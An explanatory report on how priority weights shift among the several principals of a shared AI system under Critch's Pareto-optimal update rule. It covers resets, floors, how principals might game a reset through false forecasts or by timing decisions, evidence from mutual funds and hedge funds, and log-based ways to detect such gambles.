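# Strategic behavior around scheduled resets and renegotiation of priority weights in a shared AI system

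## How priority weights shift and why principals would schedule a reset

A shared AI system acts for several people, firms or states at the same time, who are called its principals. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives as examples an office assistant that a team controls jointly, a set of household robots that a family runs together, and a web-based security service that several companies or nations share. The principals want different things, so the system needs a way to settle conflicts between them. One way is to give each principal a priority weight, a number that sets how much that principal's goals count when the system chooses what to do. Priority weights are unrelated to the weights of a neural network, which are the internal parameters that training adjusts.

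Priority weights can change as the system runs, and under some rules one principal's weight can fall to almost nothing. Principals who foresee this may agree to a reset, which moves the weights back toward a stated starting point by a rule chosen beforehand. If resets are scheduled, principals can plan around them, and some of their plans will harm the other principals or the system's work. This report is about that behavior, which is hard to understand without knowing why the weights change.

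### The update rule

The simplest scheme keeps the priority weights fixed. Each principal has a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much that principal likes them, and the system picks the action with the highest weighted sum of scores. The economist John Harsanyi supplied the classical argument for this scheme. A policy is Pareto optimal if it can't be improved for one principal without making it worse for another. When the principals hold the same beliefs about what will happen, every Pareto optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum with fixed weights.

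Principals often hold different beliefs, and then the argument fails. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what replaces it. A Pareto optimal system must meet two conditions. It must use each principal's own beliefs when it estimates how well an action serves that principal. And after each observation it must multiply each principal's weight by the probability which that principal had given to the observation. With a rescaling so that the weights again add up to 1, the update is

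$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,p_i}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}$$

where $w_i$ is principal *i*'s weight before the observation, $p_i$ is the probability that principal *i* gave to it (in view of everything the system had seen and done up to then), and $w_i'$ is the new weight. The rescaling affects no decision, because multiplying all the weights by one number leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

In his proof, Critch let the system choose between whole policies at random at the outset. The set of expected utilities that it can deliver to the principals is then convex, so every point on its Pareto boundary maximizes some weighted sum. He then imagined a coin, biased according to those weights, that decides whose beliefs about the world are true and whose goals count. Maximizing the weighted sum is the same problem as maximizing expected utility in this imaginary world. The system can't see how the coin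 fell and has to infer it from its observations. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then yields the update above.

Critch assumed that the principals know the policy and one another's beliefs, and still disagree after taking those beliefs into account. The result holds for any number of principals.

### The cake example

Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to see a cake. It can give the whole cake to one of them or cut it in half. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob's probabilities are the reverse. Neither cares about the color itself.

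Alice and Bob both start with a weight of 0.5. If the robot sees red, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving Bob all of it scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. If the robot sees green, Bob gets it. Before the robot looks, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 based on their own beliefs, compared with 20 from an even split.

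No fixed weights can match this. If Alice's weight stays below 1/3, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever its color. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it splits the cake, and above 2/3 it gives Alice all of it. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two actions tie and the robot could use the color to choose between them, but one owner would still expect at most 20. On Critch's reading, Alice and Bob have bet on the color and appointed the robot to settle the bet. A system that follows the update rule settles a small bet like this at every observation.

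### Weight collapse

A principal who keeps losing such bets eventually has almost no weight. Suppose two firms share a security system and each starts with a weight of 0.5. Firm A correctly expects 60% of alerts to be genuine, while Firm B expects 40%. Each genuine alert multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by 1.5, and each false one divides it by 1.5. If exactly 60% of the alerts are genuine, the weights change as follows.

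| Alerts so far | Genuine | False | Weight of Firm A | Weight of Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.692 | 0.308 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.835 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.983 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

This is weight collapse, the fall of a principal's priority weight to nearly zero. Firm B's forecast was off by only 20 percentage points, yet after 100 alerts B has no practical say in any decision the system makes, including decisions on matters where nobody tested its forecasts.

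A collapse can also happen in a single step. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent that follows the rule and tested it in a small grid world. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move fails with probability 0.2. In a world where moves always succeed, the agent headed towards goal 2 until frame 9, when it turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. By then the ratio of Principal 2's weight to Principal 1's had shrunk to 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of its starting value. In a world where moves can fail, the first move failed. Principal 1 had given that event a probability of zero, so its weight immediately dropped to zero. No later observation can raise it, since any multiple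 of zero is zero.

Desai and colleagues also asked how the losing side would view its prospects, because they thought that losing parties "may be tempted to end cooperation". They ran 100 simulations from each position on the agent's path, using the loser's own beliefs. Principal 2's expected reward held up until frame 9 and then fell sharply, while Principal 1's loss was clear under its own beliefs as soon as its weight reached zero. The principals were code with fixed beliefs, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how a firm or a government would react.

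### Critch's reservations

Critch is clear that a Pareto optimal rule is not necessarily a good one to adopt. In a podcast interview with the researcher Daniel Filan, he said that he does not take the theorem as normative and that many bad outcomes follow from the dynamics it describes. The weight of a principal with very inaccurate beliefs, in his words, "goes down and down and down". His interest in the rule comes from bargaining. Parties who consider sharing a system compare the proposed plan with what they would get without a deal, and a plan that could be better for one of them without making the others worse off risks failing that comparison needlessly. Implicit bets make the shared system look good to everyone when they sign, but the party with wrong beliefs signs because of those beliefs and loses out because of them later. Critch called this a trade-off between cooperation and fairness.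 He would add fairness as a constraint, but admitted that he has no theorem for the right balance. He also hoped for mechanisms that let principals share information, which would leave them with fewer disagreements to bet on.

A scheduled reset could be one such constraint. It lets the weights follow predictive accuracy for a while, then limits how long an old error can affect them.

### The price of a reset

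Resets cancel bets that both sides wanted at the start. For example, three cakes might arrive in turn, with Alice and Bob holding the same beliefs as before about each one, independently of the others. Without a reset, the weights carry over, and the third cake goes to Alice if at least two of the three are red and to Bob otherwise. Alice believes there is a 97.2% chance of at least two reds, so she expects 29.16 from that cake. Bob expects the same by his own beliefs. If a full reset returns both weights to 0.5 just before the third cake appears, Alice gets it if it is red and Bob gets it otherwise, so each expects 27. By their own beliefs, the reset reduces what each of them expects by 2.16.

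Suppose Alice is right about the colors. Bob will then get 0.84 on average from the third cake without the reset and 3 with it, and Alice loses what he gains. A reset moves value from the better predictor to the worse one. Since each principal believes it is the better predictor, each will expect the reset to benefit the other at its own expense.

The cancelled bets were probably worth less than the principals thought. In the single-cake example, each principal expects 27 from the bet, for a total of 54, but the bet yields only 30 in total because one person gets the whole cake. Dividing the cake yields 40. Someone who thinks red and green equally likely would value the bet at 15 for each principal and the even split at 20. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, make the same objection to financial markets in which people with different beliefs trade claims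 on future events. There too, the outcome depends on the ratio of the probabilities that the traders assigned to what happened. They use the term "spurious unanimity" for agreement based on contradictory beliefs, and illustrate it with a plan to renovate a pedestrian mall in their home town of Ithaca. Half the town supports the plan because it expects crowds of tourists and new business, and the other half because it expects a more pleasant center without the crowds. The plan has unanimous support even though everyone knows that half the town will be disappointed.

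Blume and colleagues proved that if two traders disagree, an allocation that is Pareto optimal by their own beliefs and leaves both with something cannot be Pareto optimal under the true probabilities, whatever those are. Limits on betting can therefore do good, but they do not always help everyone. In one of their examples, two traders give an event probabilities of 60% and 40%. An even split serves both better than the bet only if the true probability is between roughly 45% and 55%. Outside that range, the better forecaster does better with the bet. This reasoning applies reasonably well to priority weights, but the size of the gain may differ because traders consume what they win, while a change of weight matters to a principal only if it changes what the system does.

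### Why the agreement must come first

Some principals will still want a reset, even though it lowers their expected gain. A firm may doubt its own forecasts more than the model allows, or it may fear that a partner with no influence left will pull out and take its money or data along. But they have to agree to the reset before the weights shift. Once the robot has seen red, Alice's weight is 0.9 and she is about to receive a cake worth 30 to her. Going back to equal weights would leave her with 20. Bob has lost his influence over the system, so he has nothing within it to offer her in return. Any pressure he applies has to come from outside, such as a credible threat to leave. Before the robot looks, however, Alice thinks she has a 10% chance of ending up in Bob's position, and the reset would reduce a gain she expects but does not yet have.

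Critch and Russell attach a similar condition to the bets themselves. They write that more attractive contracts could lead to more successful negotiations, provided that the principals stay willing to uphold the contract once its implicit bets are settled. A reset depends on the winner keeping the promise, rather than the loser as in a bet, and by then the winner has most of the influence over the system and so the best means of breaking the promise. A promise to "look at the weights again later" is therefore worth little to a weak principal unless the rule is already in the system or in a contract, where the strong principal cannot change it alone.

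### Resets, renegotiation rounds and floors

There are several ways to write such a promise down, and they invite different conduct. A reset by rule needs no fresh consent. On the date, the system moves each weight some fraction of the way to the starting point. This fraction is the reset strength. With a strength of 1, a weight of 0.02 returns to a starting point of 0.50; with a strength of 0.25, which makes it a partial reset, it rises to 0.14. (The fixed-share rule from the theory of online forecasting works much like a very weak reset at every step.)

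Principals who schedule a renegotiation agree in advance only on when it will happen. They bargain over the new weights at that point, and the result depends heavily on the fallback, which is what each principal gets if they fail to agree.

A floor is a minimum below which no principal's weight may fall. It has no date, and it cancels only the bets that would push somebody under it. A finding by Blume and colleagues supports using floors: if traders are equally patient, any allocation that is optimal under the true probabilities and gives everyone something keeps each trader's consumption permanently above some positive level. But floors add up, so with ten principals a floor of 0.05 reserves half of the total weight. A floor can also be too low to matter. Bob needs a weight of at least 1/3 to get even half a cake, so a floor of 0.1 gets him nothing.

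The principals must also decide whether a floor raises the underlying weight or only the weight the system uses for decisions. After its 100 alerts, Firm B has a weight of 0.0003 and a floor of 0.05. If the system keeps updating the 0.0003 in the background, B needs 13 more false alerts than genuine ones before its weight rises above the floor. If the floor replaces the 0.0003, the next false alert raises B's weight above the floor.

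### Four behaviors and the evidence on them

Once a schedule exists, four kinds of behavior need watching. A principal whose weight is near zero may gamble shortly before a reset, since it has little weight left to lose and the reset will restore some of it anyway. Principals may delay a decision until their weight recovers, or rush one through while their weight is high. Before a renegotiation round, they may threaten to walk out or to block the others. They may also fight over when a reset happens, because timing can change the outcome. With a single cake, a full reset just before the robot sees the color changes nothing, and both owners still expect 27, but a full reset after the robot sees the color and before it acts forces an even split.

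No study of a deployed shared AI with scheduled resets appears to exist, and the theory does not yet cover the problem. Critch listed fallbacks and honest reporting among the open questions, noting that a principal may exaggerate its fallback to win a higher weight. *New paper* (2017), a summary of the result by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch then worked, adds that methods for learning the principals' beliefs and goals must reward honesty or withstand attempts to game the system. Critch and Russell left to future work the case in which principals keep some active control after the system is running, and every behavior listed above belongs to that case.

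Experiments with current models cover only fixed priorities. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 language models that each served several simulated users under priority rules set in advance. Most models did worse when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, carried out 94.2% of instructions correctly when requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. Models that do not reliably follow a fixed order of priority are unlikely to handle a changing one any better, though nobody has tested this. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) still treats conflicts among an agent's principals as a research question and, in part, as a choice about whose interests come first, which technical work cannot settle.

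Evidence on the four behaviors therefore has to come from theory and from existing scheduled resets and renegotiations, such as utility price reviews, performance periods in fund management, annual budgets and revisions of voting shares. These cases can show how people and organizations act when they know a reset or renegotiation is coming. They differ from a shared AI in their stakes and in how fast decisions follow one another, and how much those differences matter depends on the behavior.

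## Finding the gambles that pay just before a reset

A full reset to a fixed value cancels a principal's gains in weight as well as its losses. A principal with almost no weight may therefore have nothing to lose by gambling just before a reset, but it would keep any weight it won only until the reset.

Suppose principals A and B hold weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the system is about to observe the toss of a coin that both know to be fair. If both report a 50% chance of heads, the update rule leaves the weights unchanged. If A claims to be certain of heads while B reports 50%, heads raises A's weight to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.571 and tails reduces it to 0. A's average weight after the toss is then 0.286, down from 0.4. A later full reset returns A's weight to 0.5 whichever way the coin landed. Moving the reset date changes how many decisions A faces with a lower average weight, but it never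 raises that average.

The same holds for any exaggeration about an event whose odds the principals agree on. A's new weight rises with the probability A gave the outcome, but more and more slowly, so by raising its report A gains less on one outcome than it loses on the other. As long as extra weight is worth no more to A when it already has a lot, A does better by reporting honestly, however far away the reset is. A gamble can benefit A only if something makes gains and losses count differently.

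### A worked example

A decision that the reset cannot undo is enough to change the result. The example below is an illustration, and its numbers come from no study. A and B again hold 0.4 and 0.6, and events follow in this order:

1. Each principal reports a probability of heads, the fair coin lands, and the system updates the weights.
2. The system makes an irreversible decision, one whose effects a later change of weights cannot undo. It is worth 100 to whichever principal holds more than half of the weight, and nothing to the other.
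3. The system makes *k* ordinary decisions. Each is worth 100 times the square root of A's weight to A, so extra weight helps A less the more it already has.
4. A full reset returns both weights to 0.5.

If A reports honestly, its weight stays at 0.4. B gets the irreversible decision, and each ordinary decision is worth 63.25 to A. If A claims to be certain of heads, its weight has a 50% chance of rising to 0.571, in which case A gets the irreversible decision and 75.59 from each ordinary one. Otherwise, A gets nothing until the reset. On average, A therefore gains 50 on the irreversible decision by gambling and loses 25.45 on each ordinary decision.

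| Ordinary decisions before the reset (*k*) | A expects if honest | A expects if it claims certainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.00 | +50.00 |
| 1 | 63.25 | 87.80 | +24.55 |
| 2 | 126.49 | 125.59 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 189.74 | 163.39 | −26.35 |
| 5 | 316.23 | 238.98 | −77.25 |

The gamble is worth taking when *k* is 0 or 1, but not once *k* reaches 2. The comparison can leave out what happens after the reset, because A's weight is then 0.5 whether or not it gambled.

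A does not need to report certainty, however. On heads, any report above 75% lifts its weight past one half. If A reports 76%, it has the same chance of winning the irreversible decision but keeps a weight of 0.242 on tails. It then loses only 3.16 on average per ordinary decision, and the gamble is worthwhile with up to 15 of them before the reset. A rule that bans reports of 0% and 100% would stop the crudest version of the gamble but still allow one in which A loses less.

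B loses the 50 that A gains on the irreversible decision, so that part of the gamble only moves value from B to A. The gamble lowers their combined expected value on the ordinary decisions. If B values these by the same square-root rule, the combined expected value of each one is 140.7 under honest reports and 120.5 when A claims certainty.

B can protect itself if it sees A's report before making its own. By reporting a 67% chance of heads, B keeps A's weight just under one half when the coin lands heads, so B gets the irreversible decision however the coin lands. But the system then has to plan with two false forecasts instead of one.

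A weak principal's chance of recovering through luck is also limited. If B's probabilities are correct, no series of reports can raise the expected ratio of A's weight to B's. By Ville's inequality, the chance that A's weight ever passes one half before the reset is therefore at most its current weight divided by B's. In the example, that is 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%. A principal with a weight of 0.1 has at most an 11% chance, and one with 0.0003 has practically none. A gamble is therefore most likely to succeed for a principal that is moderately behind, rather than one whose weight has collapsed.

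### Four asymmetries

An irreversible decision lets a gain outlast the reset, while any losses from the gamble end on the reset date. Possible examples are a ten-year supply contract, the deletion of an archive or the publication of a security flaw. In the example, the gamble pays because the decision is irreversible and also goes entirely to one side. If A instead received a share in proportion to its weight, it would expect 40 from honesty and only 28.6 from claiming certainty. The combination to look for is a lasting gain that a principal can win by narrowly passing a threshold.

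A floor on A's weight limits its loss without limiting its gain. Suppose the weight can't fall below 0.1. If the coin lands tails, each ordinary decision is still worth 31.62 to A, and the average loss from claiming certainty drops from 25.45 to 9.64. The gamble is then worth taking with up to five ordinary decisions left before the reset.

A principal already at the floor may have nothing to lose by gambling. If A's weight is 0.1 and the floor is 0.1, a false claim of certainty raises the weight to 0.182 on heads and leaves it at 0.1 on tails. A gains on average from every ordinary decision that follows, whatever the date of the reset. A can also keep trying. Each correct call doubles the ratio of its weight to B's, so four in a row take its weight from 0.1 to 0.64, and a wrong call only returns it to the floor. Over 20 tosses, A has about a 48% chance of reaching 0.64 at some point. Without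 the floor, that chance could never exceed 11%.

This calculation assumes that the floor replaces the underlying weight. If the system instead keeps the underlying weight alongside the floor, a wrong claim of certainty still reduces that weight to zero. The floor then protects a weak principal's interests while giving it much less reason to gamble.

Under a majority threshold, a small change in weight matters a great deal near the threshold and not at all elsewhere. If ordinary decisions in the example also went entirely to whoever held over half the weight, A would get nothing from honesty and, on average, half of every decision's value from gambling, so A would do better to gamble for every *k*. Even without a formal vote, any system that chooses among a few distinct actions has such tipping points, like the weight of 1/3 in the cake example. A principal just below one can gain from a gamble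 that its average weight would never justify.

If the new weights depend on rank, a gain in weight before the reset can last beyond it. Suppose the reset gives 0.6 to whichever principal has the higher weight that day and 0.4 to the other, instead of returning both to 0.5. If A finishes behind, the size of the gap doesn't matter, because A starts the next period on 0.4 whether its weight was 0 or 0.4. A 50% chance of starting on 0.6 is worth 7.11 to A on each ordinary decision after the reset. If the next period contains 100 of them, claiming certainty is worthwhile for A with as many as 27 ordinary decisions left before the reset, even without any irreversible decision.

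### Why honest reports stop paying

Critch's theorem takes the principals' beliefs as known, but a working system would depend on what they report. Critch warned that a principal may inflate its fallback, and may also misstate its beliefs to exaggerate how much the system's decisions affect it. A principal may also report false beliefs to gain weight, though over a long period the update rule discourages false reports.

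To see why, suppose A believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, while B reports *r*. If the event happens, the ratio of A's weight to B's is multiplied by *q*/*r*. If it doesn't, the multiplier is (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*). By A's own beliefs, the expected change in the logarithm of the ratio is

$$p\ln\frac{q}{r}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-r}$$

A can't influence *r*, so it can only choose *q*. The expression rises until *q* equals *p*, then falls. Honest reports therefore maximize A's expected log weight if we measure that weight relative to B's (or before rescaling the weights to add up to 1). A false claim of certainty makes the expected log weight minus infinity, because it risks a weight of zero.

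Logarithms matter here because changes in them add up from one observation to the next. Over a long series, luck averages out, and the average change determines who ends up with the weight. If A reported 76% for heads on each of 20 fair tosses and ten landed heads, its weight would fall from 0.4 to about 0.03. A principal with hundreds of observations ahead of it has good reason to avoid such reports.

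A full reset returns the running total to its starting value. Shortly before the reset, too few observations remain for luck to even out. A's gain from its weight then depends on the few decisions left, so a chance of passing one half may be worth more to A than a steady average.

A near reset can encourage exaggeration without any of the four asymmetries if the principals' beliefs differ. Suppose A has a weight of 0.1 and thinks an event has a 60% chance, while B thinks 40%. One observation remains before the reset, and A values the decisions that follow in proportion to its weight. By its own beliefs, A expects a weight of 0.113 if it reports 60% and 0.130 if it claims certainty. With a long future ahead, A would be reckless to accept a 40% risk of losing all its weight permanently, because it thinks it is the better forecaster and expects honest reports to win it most of the weight in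 time. The reset removes that long-term gain from honesty, so A expects to do better by claiming certainty.

A false report can also hurt A. If A overstates the chance of an event that affects its own goals, the system will rely on that report and plan badly on A's behalf. A loses least by lying about events it otherwise doesn't care about, like the coin toss or the color of the cake.

### Evidence from mutual funds

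The largest body of data on gambling before a scheduled comparison comes from mutual fund managers. They compete on calendar-year returns, and the contest restarts each January. Finance professors Keith Brown and Laura Starks described a typical bonus in strategy+business' *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*. A manager in the top quarter of comparable funds receives 100% of base salary, one in the next quarter receives 50%, and one below the median receives no bonus. A manager who finishes last does no worse than one who finishes just below the median, so a manager who is behind late in the year has little to lose by taking more risk. This bonus scheme resembles a reset that assigns new weights by rank.

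Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested the idea on 334 growth-oriented funds. They treated each year from 1980 to 1991 as a separate tournament (the journal abstract dates the sample from 1976) and classed each fund at mid-year as a winner or loser by whether its return so far was above or below the median. They then divided each fund's return volatility in the second half of the year by its volatility in the first half, and checked which funds had an above-median ratio. Mid-year losers raised their risk more than winners did. The effect was stronger in the later years, when the industry was larger and investors paid more attention to rankings.

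The result depended on monthly returns, which provide only about six data points per half-year for estimating volatility. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the comparison with daily returns for American funds from 1985 to 1995 and found that the difference between losers and winners disappeared. He traced the earlier finding to autocorrelation, a relationship between one day's return and the next day's, which biases volatility estimates based on monthly returns.

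Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that sorting funds by mid-year return also sorts them by the risk they took. If the market rises in the first half, for example, many winners will be funds that happened to carry a lot of risk. Their risk then tends to drift back towards its usual level, which looks like winners playing safe even if no manager reacted to the ranking. After correcting for this, Schwarz still found that losing managers raised their risk in the second half.

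Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, put more emphasis on the leaders. In their model, each manager chooses how much risk to take, up to a limit, and only the winner gets a prize. With two managers, the one ahead at the halfway point takes no risk in the second half, and the one behind takes as much as possible. With three or more, the leader avoids risk only if the lead is large, because one of several rivals is more likely to get lucky. All managers take maximum risk in the first half because an early lead is valuable. This suggests that when the next reset will be based on rank, gambling may be common soon after the previous reset as well as just before the next one.

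Chen and colleagues tested the model on daily returns from 1999 to 2022, with 58,419 yearly records of individual funds in 288 tournaments. Leaders, defined as the top fifth of a fund category at the end of June, cut their annualized volatility in the second half of the year by 0.421 percentage points more than funds in the middle. But the bottom fifth also cut theirs by 0.337 points more than the middle, which the model doesn't predict. They suggest that managers with poor results may fear dismissal. When the comparison used only December, the leaders' additional cut grew to 0.821 points, and the difference between the bottom and middle funds was no longer statistically significant.

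The average effect is small next to a typical volatility of 20%, but it depends on the size of the lead. Chen and colleagues estimate that a fund 10 percentage points ahead of the leaders' cutoff would cut its volatility by 6.31 points more than the average leader, although the median leader was only about 1.5 points ahead.

The studies support the claim that managers adjust their risk to their rank and to the time left. Their findings conflict on whether managers who are behind gamble, and evidence from the newest and largest sample suggests that most of the difference in risk comes from leaders protecting their position. In a shared AI system, a leading principal could protect its position by copying its rival's forecasts, since identical reports leave the weights unchanged.

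The comparison with funds may understate how tempted a trailing principal is to gamble. A fund manager who gambles and loses can be fired, while a co-owner of a system is harder to remove. A manager also has to buy and sell real assets, whereas a principal only has to report a different number. But a few principals who know each other's history may notice and punish false reports more readily than investors who choose among hundreds of funds. Fund studies can't establish whether these differences make gambling more or less tempting overall.

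### High-water marks and the missing date

Hedge funds offer a case without a fixed end date. Their managers usually work under a high-water mark, which is the highest value the fund has reached so far, with some adjustments. The manager receives a fixed share of any return above it. Losses delay the next payment, but the manager keeps earlier ones. This pay is convex, meaning that a rise in the fund's value can earn the manager more than an equal fall costs, so it seems to encourage gambling.

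Panageas and Westerfield (2009), in *High-water marks*, showed in a mathematical model that this need not follow. Even a risk-neutral manager, who cares only about average earnings, puts a constant fraction of the fund into risky assets and keeps the rest in a safe one. The contract has no fixed end, so a large loss makes all later fees harder to earn. Panageas and Westerfield concluded that the incentive to seek risk comes from convex pay combined with a finite horizon, not from convex pay alone.

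In *Risk Choice Under High-Water Marks*, Drechsler (2010) compares this with an earlier model by the economist Jennifer Carpenter, in which a manager holds a single option that expires on a known date. That manager's risk-taking grows without limit as the fund's value approaches zero. A high-water mark works like a series of options, each replaced by a new one when it pays out, so the manager always has something left to protect.

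The same reasoning applies to priority weights. Thresholds and floors can make the value of weight convex, and a known reset date creates the finite horizon. If a full reset is due tomorrow, a principal that gambles its weight risks only its influence over today's decisions. With no reset ahead, it would risk its influence over all later decisions too. If the reset date were random, some of that later influence would still be at risk, and if the reset were partial, the principal would still bear part of any loss afterwards.

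An indefinite horizon doesn't eliminate gambling, though. Drechsler added two features to the model: investors dismiss the manager if the fund falls too far below its mark, and a departing manager receives an outside payoff, such as the chance to start a new fund. The constant level of risk is then a special case. If the outside payoff is small or the dismissal point is close to the mark, a manager who has lost money becomes more cautious. If the outside payoff is large or the dismissal point is far off, the manager takes more risk as losses grow, which Drechsler calls "gambling for resurrection". For a shared AI system, the outside payoff corresponds to what a principal could get on its own. A firm with a good system of its own ready to use has less reason to protect its weight in the shared one.

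Models also differ on some details. In Drechsler's model, a higher management fee, which the manager receives regardless of performance, reduces risk because it makes the job more worth keeping. In *Hedge fund fee structure and risk exposure*, the same kind of fee increases risk because it insures the manager's income. In that model, the share of the fund in equities also rises faster and faster as the fund falls further below its mark. With a rule that closes the fund after large losses, risk instead either falls with distance below the mark or rises at first and then falls.

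Data on hedge funds show more risk after losses. Ray (2015), in *The Downside of High Water Marks*, studied a large sample of hedge funds and found that the further a fund fell below its mark, the more its later returns varied and the more often it closed. Its expected return relative to risk also fell. This is consistent with Panageas and Westerfield's point about horizons, because real managers can be dismissed or leave to start again, but it means that removing the reset date would not guarantee honest reports. The comparison with hedge funds is also looser than the one with fund tournaments, because a hedge fund can recover from a loss at its own pace, while a principal's weight depends on how its forecasts compare with everyone else's.

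### Signs of a gamble in the log

The people who run a shared system can look for profitable gambles before anyone makes one. For each irreversible decision on the calendar, they can count the ordinary decisions between it and the next reset and work out which principals could pass the relevant threshold in time. With two principals and a threshold of one half, A passes it if its report for the outcome that occurs is above

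$$q^*=r\,\frac{w_B}{w_A}$$

where *r* is B's report and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights before the observation. In the worked example this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75. A principal with a weight of 0.3 would need a report of 117% on a fair coin, so it can't pass one half on a single toss and would need two correct calls in a row.

To detect gambles afterwards, the log should contain:

- each principal's probability reports, with the time of each and the reports of others that it could already see;
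- the outcome of each observation, and the weights before and after it;
- every decision, including whether it was irreversible and how close the weights were to changing it;
- the date of each reset and the time at which the principals learned of it.

A gamble like A's would show up as an unusually confident report from a principal just below a threshold, shortly before an irreversible decision and a reset. Other signs are that the event mattered little to the principal's own goals and that its reports became moderate again once it had passed the threshold. A careful gambler would avoid claiming certainty, so reports only slightly above *q\** deserve as much attention as extreme ones. If a principal's reports are repeatedly just above *q\**, this is unlikely to be chance.

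A few wrong forecasts can be informative, although one proves nothing. Suppose a principal gives a 95% probability to each of five events shortly before resets. If those probabilities are accurate, the chance that two or more of the events don't happen is about 2%. If each event had a 50% chance, that chance is 81%. The test works only when the events are independent, and we can't use it to distinguish gambling from overconfidence.

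Comparing the same principal's forecasts at different times helps to distinguish overconfidence from gambling. An overconfident forecaster makes similar mistakes throughout the period, while a gambler's confidence rises when there is something to win. An honest forecaster may also become more confident near a reset because new information has arrived, but then its forecasts should also become more accurate.

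The dispute over mutual funds shows how such comparisons can mislead. Busse's result shows that a few rough measurements can create a pattern that better data remove. Schwarz's sorting bias applies here too. Principals with very high or very low weights at mid-period will often be those that made bold forecasts and were lucky or unlucky, so their later reports may look more cautious even if they never thought about the reset. It is therefore safer to compare a principal's reports before a reset that follows an irreversible decision with its reports on similar events before resets where no such decision was due, and to choose the comparison before looking at who won.

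## Decisions delayed or rushed because weights are about to change

A principal can gamble before a reset to try to change its weight, or it can accept its weight and change the date of a decision. A principal that is about to gain weight wants to postpone important decisions until after the reset, while one that is about to lose weight wants to make them before it and make them hard to undo.

A principal can delay or rush a decision while reporting honest forecasts and without trying to change the reset date. To delay a decision, it can ask for more analysis, hold back data that the system needs or not raise the matter yet. To rush one, it can call the matter urgent, skip a review or push for a ten-year contract where one year would do.

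### A worked example

In this invented example, A has a weight of 0.3 and B has 0.7, and a full reset will return both to 0.5. The system divides the benefits of a decision, worth 100 in total before any delay, in proportion to the weights on the day it decides. Each step of delay destroys 5% of the value.

If the system decides now, A gets 30 and B gets 70. If it waits *n* steps, until just after the reset, each gets 50 × 0.95ⁿ.

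| Steps until just after the reset | Each gets by waiting | Change for A | Change for B | Combined change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5 | +17.5 | −22.5 | −5.0 |
| 5 | 38.7 | +8.7 | −31.3 | −22.6 |
| 9 | 31.5 | +1.5 | −38.5 | −37.0 |
| 10 | 29.9 | −0.1 | −40.1 | −40.1 |

A gains from waiting up to nine steps. At nine steps it gains only 1.5, and B loses 38.5.

B has the opposite motive, to rush the decision through before the reset. Suppose the decision isn't ready and rushing it would destroy part of its value. If delay didn't reduce B's payoff, B would get 50 by waiting, so B would gain from deciding early unless rushing destroyed more than about 29% of the value (70 × 0.71 is roughly 50). Because delay does reduce the payoff, B would accept a loss from rushing of up to 32% if the wait is one step and up to 45% if it is five.

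A and B could often do better by making a deal. With five steps to go, waiting gives them 38.7 each, or 77.4 together, while a decision that is ready now is worth 100, so an even split today would leave both better off. But the principals can't divide the benefits of many decisions this way. B would then have to compensate A differently, perhaps by conceding a later decision, and A's acceptance would depend on whether it trusts B to keep that promise.

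### When promises are not enough

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, used the same difficulty to explain why states fight costly wars even when both sides know a settlement would leave them better off. In his model, two sides share a stream of benefits, and either can at any time lock in a payoff for itself by an act that destroys part of the stream. His examples of such acts include wars, coups, and a government shielding a policy from its opponents before it loses power.

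The side that is growing stronger would like to pay the other not to act. It can offer everything available today and part of what comes later. It cannot credibly promise to accept less later than it could then secure by acting alone, since it would have no reason to keep that promise. If the best credible offer is worth less than what the declining side can lock in now, the declining side acts. With A as the side that is gaining power, this happens when

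$$\delta M_A(t+1)-M_A(t)\;>\;V-\left[M_A(t)+M_B(t)\right]$$

where $M_A(t)$ and $M_B(t)$ are what A and B could each secure by acting alone at step *t*, $V$ is the total value to divide, and $\delta$ is the value today of one unit received a step later. The left side measures how much A's power grows in a step. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two save by agreeing.

Suppose the shared system produces benefits worth 100 at every step, and each principal can lock in a share equal to its weight, but doing so destroys 10% of the benefits. B can then secure 63 per step before the reset. A can secure 27 before it and 45 after it, or 42.75 when discounted by 5%. A's power grows by 15.75 and the surplus is only 10, so B locks in its share. If locking in destroyed 20%, A's power would grow by 14 and the surplus would be 20, so a deal would be possible. B locks in its share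 when doing so destroys less than about 15% of the benefits. This threshold is lower than the 29% in the first example because A would also lose something by acting alone after the reset. A would therefore settle for less than half, which gives B more to gain by waiting.

Powell found the same condition behind pre-emptive attacks, where waiting gives the opponent the advantage of striking first. It also applies when the disputed thing is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. The principals of a shared system face a similar dispute if they must decide which events to forecast in future, because that choice affects their later weights.

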